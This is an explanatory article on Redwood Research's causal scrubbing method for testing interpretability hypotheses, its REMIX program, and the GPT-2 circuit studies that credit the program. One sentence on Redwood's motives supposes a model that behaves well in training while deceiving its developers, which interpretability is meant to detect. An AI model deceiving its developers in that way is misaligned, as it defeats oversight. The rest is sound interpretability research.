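# REMIX and causal scrubbing: how Redwood Research's hypothesis-testing method was used in its interpretability program

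## The method: how causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model (late 2022)

REMIX was a month-long research program on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, first ran it in the winter of 2022–23. Many newcomers would be explaining different model behaviors in parallel, and Redwood expected unreliable results unless they all held their explanations to the same standard of evidence. Redwood proposed using causal scrubbing, a method it published in December 2022, as that standard.

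### Transformers and circuits

The networks are transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. A layer usually has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

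*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer's design in a form that later work has relied on heavily. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream, a running total of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers, and adds its own output to that total. The heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. This makes it natural to draw a transformer as a graph in which each component is a node, with an edge to every component in later layers. Each edge represents the earlier component's contribution to the later one's input. Since that input is a sum, a researcher can change one contribution and leave the rest alone.

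A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behavior. The best-known example at the time came from Redwood. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced this behavior, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output.

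Researchers mostly designed their checks of whether such an account was right case by case. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a November 2022 Redwood draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives two examples. One team, studying where GPT-2 stores facts, replaced the activations (the numbers a component produces on a given input) of the neurons it held responsible, and the model then behaved as though an edited fact were true. Another team offered six separate lines of evidence in its study of induction heads, which are attention heads that, after "A B … A", look back to B and predict it again.

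The most common check was to remove part of a model and see how its behavior changed. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with average activations and measured how much higher the model still scored the right name than the wrong one. This gap was 87% as large as the full model's. They then tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after losing the same heads, but a search found sets of heads whose removal made the two gaps differ by as much as 87% of the original gap. Removing all the name movers at once reduced the full model's gap by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

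These tests were more careful than most, but they still mainly checked which components matter. Deletion is much less suited to checking what information a component carries. With deletion, a reviewer also had to understand each model and explanation in depth before judging the explanation, which is slow for one project and infeasible for dozens. *Causal Scrubbing*, the Redwood Research post that introduced the method, compares the intended approach to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a general property of the code and a tool generates the test cases.

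### What counts as a hypothesis

Generating tests automatically requires an explanation in a fixed form. The setup starts with a dataset D and a function f that assigns a number to each input x. The behavior to explain is the average of f over the dataset, written E[f(x)] for x drawn from D. Usually f is the model's loss, a measure of its error, so the task is to explain why the model does well on D. Each x includes its label because computing a loss requires the right answer.

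A hypothesis is then a triple, h = (G, I, c).

- G is a computational graph of the model, loss function included. It must give the same output as f on every input in the dataset, a condition known as extensional equality.
- I is the interpretation graph, a simpler and human-readable computation that the model supposedly performs.
- c is a mapping that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever I has an edge between two nodes, G must have an edge between their partners.

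Both graphs have one input node and one output node, and c pairs their input nodes with each other, and likewise their output nodes. Under the hypothesis, any node of G that c doesn't pair with a node of I is unimportant for the behavior.

The mapping c pairs a node labeled "is the first number above 3?" with a component of the model, but it doesn't specify how to read yes or no from that component's activation. Causal scrubbing doesn't need this information because it tests a weaker claim: if two inputs give the same value at a node of I, then their activations at the partner node in G should be interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) illustrates this with a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. The method may replace that node's activation with its activation on a different even input, and the model's output should not change.

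Researchers have considerable freedom in how they write G. They can duplicate a head whose output serves two purposes, so that each copy has its own counterpart in I. They can also split an activation into its component along one direction and a remainder, and propose that only the first part matters. This lets a hypothesis concern something finer than a whole head or MLP. But researchers can rewrite the same function in endlessly many ways, some of them trivial, and Chan and colleagues considered this one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

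### The algorithm

A hypothesis in this form allows two kinds of replacement. If a component has a counterpart in I, its activation can be replaced with the activation from any other input that gives the counterpart the same value. If a component or connection is unimportant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. Redwood called both kinds resampling ablation, because the new activation always comes from running the model on another input in the dataset.

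Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements in the same run, working backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from D and start at the output node.
2. Look at each node of G that feeds directly into the current one. If the feeding node is important, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on the value of that node's partner in I. Move to the feeding node and repeat this step there, with the new input as the reference.
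3. If the feeding node is unimportant, take its activation on a random input. All the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
4. On reaching the input of the model, return the current reference input. Then compute each node from the values collected for it, until the output is complete.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the results. When f is a loss, this average is the scrubbed loss.

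A component that influences the output along two paths gets a separate draw for each path. The algorithm effectively unrolls the network into a tree, with one copy of the input at the end of every branch. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph. In Redwood's study of a small transformer that classifies whether parentheses are balanced, the final hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

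Without the sharing rule in step 3, the result would depend on how someone drew the graph. An attention layer can appear as one node or as a node per head, and sampling separately for every node would scramble the second version more thoroughly. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* also has a proof that, among all the ways of choosing inputs for the branches, the procedure produces the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution in which every node of the interpretation graph still receives the same mix of values as on ordinary data.

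The usual deletion checks removed either the parts outside a circuit, to see whether the behavior remained, or parts inside it, to see whether the behavior got worse. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally restates causal scrubbing as an intervention on every connection in the network, in which connections inside the circuit receive values from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The method can therefore test what a component computes as well as where the computation happens.

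### One pass through a toy model

Chan and colleagues illustrate the replacements with a small model. Each input consists of three numbers and a label, for instance (5, 6, 7, True). Components A, B and C each receive the three numbers, D receives the outputs of A, B and C, and the loss compares D's output with the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D takes their OR, which is true if at least one check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are unimportant.

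The reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). Both checks succeed on it, so D is True in the interpretation graph. The first replacement input below, (8, 0, 4, True), comes from Redwood's example. The later ones are illustrative, and any others that meet the conditions would work.

| Draw for | Condition | Input drawn | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | none | (5, 6, 7, True) | the label, True |
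| D | at least one of the first two numbers above 3 | (8, 0, 4, True) | nothing directly; it fixes the conditions for A and B |
| A | first number above 3, as with the 8 | (9, 1, 2, True) | 9 as A's first number |
| A's unimportant inputs | none | (3, 4, 1, True) | 4 and 1 as A's second and third numbers |
| B | second number not above 3, as with the 0 | (4, 2, 8, True) | 2 as B's second number |
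| B's unimportant inputs | none | (1, 3, 0, False) | 1 and 0 as B's first and third numbers |
| C | none | (2, 1, 9, False) | C's activation on this input |

A now runs on (9, 4, 1), B on (1, 2, 0) and C on (2, 1, 9). D combines their outputs, and the loss compares the result with the label True. None of the numbers in the original triple enter the calculation. B's check now fails where it originally succeeded, because the conditions for A and B came from (8, 0, 4) instead of (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, the loss should still be about the same, because A's check succeeds and so the OR is still true.

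Suppose that A actually checks whether the first number exceeds 6. In A's row, the algorithm could have drawn (4, 1, 2, True), because 4 and 8 are equivalent under the hypothesis. A's check would then fail along with B's, D would output false when the label is True, and the loss would jump. Over many runs, such errors raise the scrubbed loss. Because the tests are generated from the hypothesis, nobody has to think of trying 4 in advance, which is the method's appeal.

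### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Older methods removed a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Wang and colleagues had already chosen averages because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant, and their results with zero were noisy. Redwood's causal scrubbing team rejected both methods, starting from the question of what it means to say "this component doesn't matter".

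Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no task-relevant information about the current input. They can hardly mean that the model would work with any activation there, since a huge value would break almost any model. Replacing the component's activation with one from a random other input tests the claim, because the replacement looks like the component's normal output and lacks only the link to the current input.

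The *Causal scrubbing* appendix sets out three objections to replacing activations with zeros or averages. Both can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, because even the average of many activations may not resemble any of them. The effect on measured performance can then mislead in either direction. For example, a model that predicts quantities might give larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its average activation. Averaging the module would then look harmful on data where the model already guesses too high and helpful on data where it guesses too low, even though the module is irrelevant in both cases.

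The third objection is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. Redwood gives the example of a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2, and falls back on M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback, so performance barely suffers and M2 seems useless. If M2's activation is instead replaced with one from another input, M2 appears to be working but delivers the wrong information, and performance drops. Redwood admits that the example is somewhat unrealistic. It resembles what happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues also suspected dropout, but this doesn't establish that resampling would have prevented the takeover.

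Resampling has since become a common alternative to averaging, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), but the choice of method remains unsettled. The same paper lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that can change the outcome and that researchers often leave unstated. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes Li and Janson's optimal ablation, an alternative that uses the constant that raises the model's loss least. Researchers also still often zero single heads, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives some reason for caution about this. In its main experiment, the task-specific effect of the selected heads was barely distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and a rerun weakened the result further (p = 0.274).

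Resampling also requires the dataset to contain suitable substitutes. If a hypothesis treats all texts with certain names at certain positions as equivalent, but only one text in the dataset fits, there is nothing to swap in and the test is uninformative.

### The score and what it can establish

The scrubbed loss means little by itself, so Redwood placed it on a scale between two reference points:

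loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The original loss is the untouched model's loss and corresponds to 100%. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the model's answers no longer had a connection to the questions. The baseline loss corresponds to 0%, the score of someone who has no idea why the model answers as it does.

For example, the parenthesis model's original loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30. Under Redwood's most detailed explanation, the scrubbed loss was 1.22, so the loss recovered was (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 72%. However, the scrubbed loss was still higher than the loss of roughly 0.57 from giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced, which was the proportion of balanced strings in the dataset. The shuffled baseline is easy to beat because a confident model's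 wrong answers add far more loss than a cautious guesser's.

The percentage can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%. With a baseline loss of 4 and an original loss of 1, a scrubbed loss of 5 gives −33%, meaning the replacements made the model worse than shuffled labels would. A scrubbed loss of 0.7 gives 110%, which can happen when the replacements remove something that was hurting the model on this dataset, such as random interference or heads that push against the right answer. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix therefore treats the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and warns that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

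A low score means that something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing, because the replacements would have been harmless if the hypothesis were true. For example, Redwood tested a simple version of the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. In this account, the head matches the current token against earlier ones and copies what came next. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised it to let information flow along more paths, for example by allowing the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and recovered 86%.

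Strictly, 86% refutes the hypothesis, as would any real shortfall from 100%, because the algorithm only makes swaps between inputs that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent. In practice, Redwood Research accepted hypotheses that fell short of 100% and acknowledged the inconsistency.

A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis, and Redwood Research told prospective REMIX participants that the algorithm could reject explanations but not confirm them. Its designers had at one point hoped for something like Lean or Coq, programs that check mathematical proofs, but concluded that no efficient procedure was likely to catch every false explanation. Causal scrubbing can miss false explanations partly because it compares the model's average performance before and after the swaps, and errors can offset each other in an average. It also cannot separate two features that always occur together in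 the dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related tests. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a later post about the method's errors, suggested thinking of the method as a way to compute a prediction that follows from the hypothesis, and a false hypothesis can yield a correct prediction.

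A vague hypothesis can also score well without explaining anything. For example, one that treats the whole model as a single node that outputs the right answer permits hardly any damaging swaps, so its score is nearly perfect. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements and so risk a lower score. In the parenthesis study, two pairings of Redwood's three claims recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, while all three together recovered the 72% above. The most specific explanation scored lowest, so scores should be compared only while taking into account how specific each hypothesis is.

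## The program: aims, training week and practical demands (winter 2022–23)

Redwood opened applications for REMIX on October 27, 2022, before it published causal scrubbing. It expected to accept 30 to 50 people, who would come to Berkeley for at least a month, mostly in December or January (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*). Redwood would cover housing and travel and pay participants for their time. Applicants needed to know Python, linear algebra and a standard machine-learning library, but didn't need experience in interpretability. Anyone unfamiliar with transformers would first build one by working through training materials. Redwood especially wanted people who had done empirical science of any kind, since most of the work would be designing experiments and interpreting the results.

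Participants didn't have to bring research plans, because Redwood staff would direct the research by default. Staff expected the largest group in January, with some people coming earlier to try out the materials. A few participants would act as team leaders and stay for about two months.

How many people actually came is unclear. On its page about the program, Redwood Research gives no attendance figure or exact dates.

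### Why Redwood wanted many people working in parallel

Redwood had one detailed account of a behavior in GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit, and didn't know how far the findings carried over to other tasks or models. With many more such accounts, it could check whether different models solve the same task in similar ways and how good the existing techniques were. Redwood also hoped to hire some of the participants and to practice running a large research collaboration, which it thought alignment work might one day need. In the long run, it wanted to use interpretability to distinguish a model that is helpful for the right reasons from one that behaves identically in training but is deceiving its developers.

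The main obstacle to working in parallel was review. Nadeau and colleagues expected causal scrubbing to make reviewing far more efficient, because reviewers could spot a problem from a low score before studying the project in depth. A high score, however, couldn't confirm an explanation.

They therefore planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that participants submitted to internal review. Before that, participants could explore with any techniques they liked. The announcement set no minimum score, so reviewers would still have to judge how good a partial explanation was.

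Most participants would probably study the same model, GPT-2 small, and Redwood considered a shared wiki where they could cross-reference observations about its parts.

In the announcement, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood cautioned that Redwood had chosen its earlier behaviors because they looked easy to explain. Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys only where the light is good. Tasks like IOI, which a simple algorithm can solve, were probably exceptions. When Redwood looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found what seemed to be a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that most of what language models do looks more like this. Shlegeris still thought more easy examples were worth having, though perhaps not after another ten or so. Redwood also ran REMIX partly to train people and gain experience with large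 projects, because Shlegeris saw strong reasons to doubt that the research alone would justify the program.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, welcomed the method in a comment on Redwood Research's post about it, but worried that it set too high a bar for calling something a circuit. Nanda hoped REMIX would help show whether causal scrubbing could find circuits as well as check them, and how often well-meaning people would get false positives (wrong explanations that passed).

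Another commenter replied that searching had been fairly easy. A researcher can resample each head and MLP, keep the ones whose replacement lowers the model's performance most, and repeat the search among the components that feed into those. This finds components that matter, but someone still has to work out what they compute. Nanda's second question is harder to answer, because counting false positives requires some other way of knowing which explanations are wrong.

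### The first week

Redwood modeled the training week on MLAB, its machine-learning bootcamp, with a prepared curriculum and programming in pairs. The planned schedule was:

- **Monday:** use Redwood's software to take a model's computational graph apart, read off the outputs of individual attention heads, and run intervention experiments.
- **Tuesday:** reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model.
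- **Wednesday:** study the same induction heads with causal scrubbing.
- **Thursday:** reproduce some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on the parenthesis classifier.
- **Friday:** reproduce some of the IOI results.

After that, participants would work in small groups, both doing their own investigations and reading and criticizing other groups' findings. Wednesday's and Thursday's exercises came from studies that Redwood staff had already completed, which show the kind of work expected of participants.

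### Induction heads in a two-layer model

The first study used a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers looked at where the heads attended and identified two induction heads in layer 1 (1.5 and 1.6) and a head in layer 0 (0.0) that mostly attends to the previous token.

The researchers built the dataset from web text, cutting each text off after one of a chosen set of tokens. They chose tokens after which, on average, an induction rule predicted the next token better than simple statistics about which token usually follows. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in any particular text, so the model's task included determining when to use induction, and a good explanation would have to cover that too.

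The model's original loss on this dataset was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and left everything else alone, the loss rose to 0.213. They used this gap of 0.053 as their scale, so a hypothesis that preserved none of the induction heads' contribution would score 0%.

Testing the standard account of induction requires splitting an attention head into three parts. The head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at every position it can attend to, and it attends most where the key matches the query. It then copies information, called the *value*, from that position.

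Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into " D", "urs" and "ley". According to the standard account, head 0.0 has already marked the first "ley" as a token that follows "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the marked "ley" and predicts that "ley" comes next.

The researchers turned this into three claims. The query depends only on the current token, the key depends only on head 0.0 looking at the previous token, and the value depends only on the token being copied. They tested each claim by taking all other information from a second, unrelated text. The query claim recovered 51% of the loss, the key claim 79% and the value claim 90%. Together they recovered only the 35% reported earlier, for a loss of 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053, or about 0.194.

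When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers who had studied induction heads earlier, their guesses at the score were roughly right. They evidently already regarded the standard account as a simplification, and the test measured how much it left out.

Redwood then refined the hypothesis four times:

1. **Average attention.** Most heads in layer 0 attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way. The first refinement let the induction heads use this information from all the layer 0 heads. The attention patterns still came from the unrelated text, so they couldn't carry information about the right answer.
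2. **Three tokens.** An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as " D" and "urs" do in the example. The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it.
3. **Four heads left intact.** Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Swapping in another text's attention pattern destroys this, because the copies are in different places there. The third refinement left these heads and head 0.0 undisturbed when computing queries and keys.
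4. **Three heads simplified.** In layer 0, attending to an earlier copy of a token has the same effect as attending to the token itself. The fourth refinement therefore split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into what they would produce if they attended only to the current token, plus an error term. For the queries, only the first part came from the real text. The rest of the hypothesis went back to the second refinement.

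| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Four heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| Three heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The researchers preferred the last hypothesis even though it scored five points lower than the one before it. The earlier hypothesis scored high partly because it left four heads intact, which exempted them from the test. The last one specifies what three of those heads do and tests that claim by replacement, which raises the loss by less than 0.003.

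Most of the remaining shortfall came from the keys. Head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. It behaves differently around quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a period. In an appendix, the researchers added a crude rule for these exceptions and raised the total to 89%, although they said the rule was clearly somewhat wrong.

Even the best of these hypotheses explains less than its score might suggest. Each node in the interpretation graph just passes on its input, so the hypotheses specify which information reaches the induction heads but little about what the heads do with it. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't reached a fully specific or fully human-understandable account.

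### The parenthesis classifier

The second study used a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, which Redwood had trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It was right on 99.99% of random strings.

A string of parentheses is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. For example, "())(" has two of each but fails the second condition immediately, because nothing closes the final parenthesis. Reading from left to right with the roles reversed would work equally well, but this model happened to learn the right-to-left version.

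Redwood had already investigated the model with other methods and had an informal explanation, which it turned into three claims:

- **Claim 1:** Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 performs the right-to-left test.
- **Claim 2:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has computed the proportion of opening parentheses in the string.
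- **Claim 3:** Head 2.1 uses information from every position, and what matters at each one is whether the right-to-left test has failed there.

Redwood Research found that Claim 1 alone recovered 93% of the loss. Adding Claim 2 reduced this to the 88% mentioned earlier, adding Claim 3 instead reduced it to 84%, and adding both reduced it to 72%. The errors accumulated, and the full hypothesis left roughly as much loss unrecovered as the two partial hypotheses combined.

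These scores can be hard to interpret. An early version of Claim 1 was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only whether the counts were equal. This version recovered 88%, and the researchers could not tell from that figure that they had described the wrong feature. They knew from their earlier work that the heads also check the first parenthesis, and adding this raised the score to 93%. The two features occur together so often in random strings that confusing them lowers the score only slightly.

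Claim 2 raised a similar concern. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's output with its output on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the 88% evidently came from other parts of the hypothesis.

Claim 3 had the opposite problem, because a small error had a large effect. Testing it means drawing a separate string for every position, up to 40 in all, and head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if it detects a failure at any of them, so one unlucky draw can spoil the result. The first version recovered 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. When the researchers accounted for head 0.0 also attending somewhat to parentheses further left, the score rose to 84%.

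Redwood also tried making the first version of Claim 3 more specific by splitting each position's input into parts and sampling each part separately. More replacements should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing parts from several strings had sometimes diluted a misleading signal that the string was unbalanced. Redwood concluded that the gain was not legitimate, since the same hypothesis also allowed sampling the parts together, which gave the lower score.

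The scores for induction heads (86%) and the parenthesis classifier (72%) don't show that Redwood understood induction heads better, because the two studies define 0% differently. In the parenthesis study, 0% is a loss of 4.30, the result of shuffling the labels. In the induction study, it is a loss of 0.213, the result of disrupting two heads in a model that otherwise works normally. This choice strongly affects the score. If shuffling the labels in the induction study had given a loss of 3, and that loss had been used as 0%, the standard account of induction would have scored (3 − 0.194) / (3 − 0.160), or about 99%, with the same scrubbed model.

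### What a test required in practice

A Redwood researcher quoted in the announcement said it was often easy to have a hunch about part of a model but hard to find a suitable test for it. A partly correct hunch could fail because the researcher had not stated it carefully enough. Preparing a hypothesis for causal scrubbing also took considerable work.

Researchers first had to rewrite the model's graph so that each claim concerned a separate node. In the induction study, this meant separating queries, keys and values, then separating attention to the previous token from attention to everything else. Redwood Research also describes cases where several components compute one feature, and the researcher has to decide whether to merge them so they share a replacement input or keep them separate so each gets its own. The parenthesis study showed that these choices can change the score, and an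 informal explanation usually doesn't specify them.

The rewritten graph can also become very large, because many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Redwood Research proposed copying each of these neurons once per feature, with an error term for whatever remains. An explanation then has to be about as big as the model would be if every neuron responded to only one feature.

Redwood wrote its own library, rust_circuit, for rewriting graphs and sending different inputs along different paths. Nadeau and colleagues promoted it as a way to run experiments that would be painful and error-prone with other tools, and the REMIX teaching materials relied on it. However, it was difficult for outsiders to learn. The researchers on the parenthesis study warned that the details of their code would take time to understand. In the comments under Redwood's post, a team member advised people who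 wanted to use causal scrubbing to write their own version from scratch, since Redwood's software was probably more trouble than it was worth. One reader built a limited version over a weekend and got it to work on one example.

Finding matching inputs was easy for the parentheses task, because Redwood could draw on 100,000 short strings. The researchers still needed extra conditions. For example, a replacement for the tenth position had to come from a string with at least ten parentheses. Matching inputs are much harder to find in ordinary text, because two sentences rarely share several specific features. In the main induction hypotheses, Redwood avoided this problem by treating each piece of information as either essential or irrelevant, so any other text could supply the replacements. A participant who wanted to specify what a component computes, and not only where its information comes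 from, would usually need matching inputs.

Requiring feature values to be exactly equal works well for yes-or-no questions but is awkward for quantities. If a head tracks the proportion of opening parentheses, a string with 50% and one with 51% count as different, even if the model treats them almost identically. Researchers can solve this by grouping similar values, but they are then claiming that everything within a group is interchangeable.

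For quantities, Redwood Research also suggests writing a formula that predicts the component's activation from the input and testing whether the prediction error matters. In the parenthesis study, the researchers predicted head 0.0's output from the proportion of opening parentheses and swapped the errors between strings at random. The score barely changed, which supported their formula, but they had to study the head's weights and attention patterns in detail to find that formula.

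**Computing time.** Tests could be very slow because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In an interpretation with 12 layers of two nodes, where each node feeds both nodes in the next layer, there are 2¹², or 4,096, routes from the first layer to a single output. With three nodes per layer, there are 531,441. Sparse interpretations need much less computation, and the full parenthesis hypothesis needed only 51 inputs, 42 of them for head 2.1. But GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and participants were supposed to keep making their hypotheses more detailed. In the comments on its post, Redwood Research acknowledged the problem and said it had made several efforts to fix it.

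## The research that came out of REMIX (spring 2023)

Two papers from spring 2023 credit REMIX. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) explains how GPT-2 small completes a date range with a plausible end year. Hanna and Liu did the work as part of the program, and Variengien, an intern at Redwood, supervised it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to automate part of the search for circuits. Conmy and colleagues wrote that the work would have been impossible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and thanked Oliver Hayman for working on an earlier prototype during the program. They didn't say in the paper whether any of them were participants.

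Redwood Research lists no resulting papers on its page about REMIX, so these two probably give only a partial view of what participants did.

### The greater-than task

A model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and Liu generated sentences of this form from 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "voyage" and "siege", with start years from the 12th to the 18th century. They left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token. For example, 1700 is always one token, so GPT-2 isn't expected to predict "00" after "17".

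They scored the model by its probability difference:

probability difference = (total probability of years after the start year) − (total probability of all other years)

Here "years" means the possible two-digit endings. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences, and its most likely answer was always valid. A model could also score well by always answering "99", so the researchers added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this measure, which showed that its answers depended on the start year.

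### Path patching

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit using path patching, which changes the input along chosen paths through a model and leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues had introduced it in their IOI study to measure how one attention head affects a later component. They changed that head's output, held the other heads at their original activations, and recorded what the later component would compute. They then ran the model again, setting only the later component to its recorded value.

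Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. Their paper came from Redwood in the same spring but doesn't mention REMIX, so it doesn't count as a product of the program. It illustrates the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to the residual stream. The network computes:

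f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Replacing only the first x changes what f₁ receives from f₀, but not f₀'s direct contribution to the output. Ordinary patching of f₀ would change both, so the researcher couldn't tell which one mattered.

To make the replacement inputs, Hanna and Liu changed the last two digits of each sentence's start year to 01. A component that normally favors years after 32 would then favor years after 01, including many wrong answers. If patching a path lowered the probability difference, the path carried information about the start year that the model used.

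### The circuit

The researchers began at the output and worked backward. They patched the direct contribution of each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, on 490 sentences. MLPs 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1.

An MLP only processes its own position, so these MLPs couldn't get the start year from another position directly. The researchers looked for the components that passed the start year to them. For example, to find what MLP 10 relied on, they patched each earlier component along two paths at once, one through MLP 10 straight to the output and one through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. MLPs 10 and 11 relied mostly on the earlier MLPs in the group. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

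The researchers then examined what each component does. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the start year. The researchers interpreted the heads' outputs with the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for possible next tokens as though it were the model's final vector. The start year itself scored highest, so the heads seem to copy it to the end of the sentence.

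The MLPs appear to do the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, and MLP 11 mainly raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and affects the output mostly through later MLPs. Patching its direct contribution lowered performance by 14%, while patching its contribution through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct contribution mattered more (56%, compared with 16% through later MLPs).

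Even within MLP 10, no single neuron performs the comparison. Each neuron raises some years and lowers others in a fixed pattern, and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. Most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect when patched, but the ten most important ones together performed a rough version of greater-than.

It is less clear how the heads represent the year. Their outputs were arranged in order of start year, which could help in comparing numbers, but this arrangement may have little to do with how the model makes the comparison. Removing the dimensions that showed the order barely affected the model. A more thorough method, which erased all the year information that a linear function could read from the heads' outputs, lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

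### How the circuit was tested

In the main test, the researchers gave the original sentences to the circuit's paths and the 01 sentences to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the full model's, although the rounded figures give 89.0%. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6.0% to 8%, so the circuit separated valid from invalid years slightly more sharply than the full model.

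They also did the reverse, giving the 01 sentences to the circuit and the original sentences to everything else. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. In the IOI study, by contrast, other heads took over when researchers removed the name movers. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the corrupted greater-than circuit was still active and pushing toward wrong years.

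This circuit began at the heads, so in an appendix the researchers traced the start year back to the input. The start year reaches the heads mainly through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. With these components included, the probability difference was 71.5%, almost the same as before. However, the test left the heads' queries intact, so it didn't show what determines which tokens the heads attend to.

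### How this differs from causal scrubbing

Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing, but neither the paper nor its appendices report a scrubbing run. If Hanna and Liu did one for Redwood, they didn't publish it.

Like causal scrubbing, their main test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Path patching takes much less compute because it needs only two inputs per run, the original and one replacement.

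Causal scrubbing, however, would draw the replacements at random from the dataset, so the noun, the century and the start year could all change. The 01 sentences change only the last two digits of the start year. They make the test easier in one way, because the rest of the model still receives the right noun and century, but harder in another. If a random replacement for 1732 had the start year 1790, the components outside the circuit would favor years after 90, which are also valid answers for 1732. With 1701, those components also favor wrong answers.

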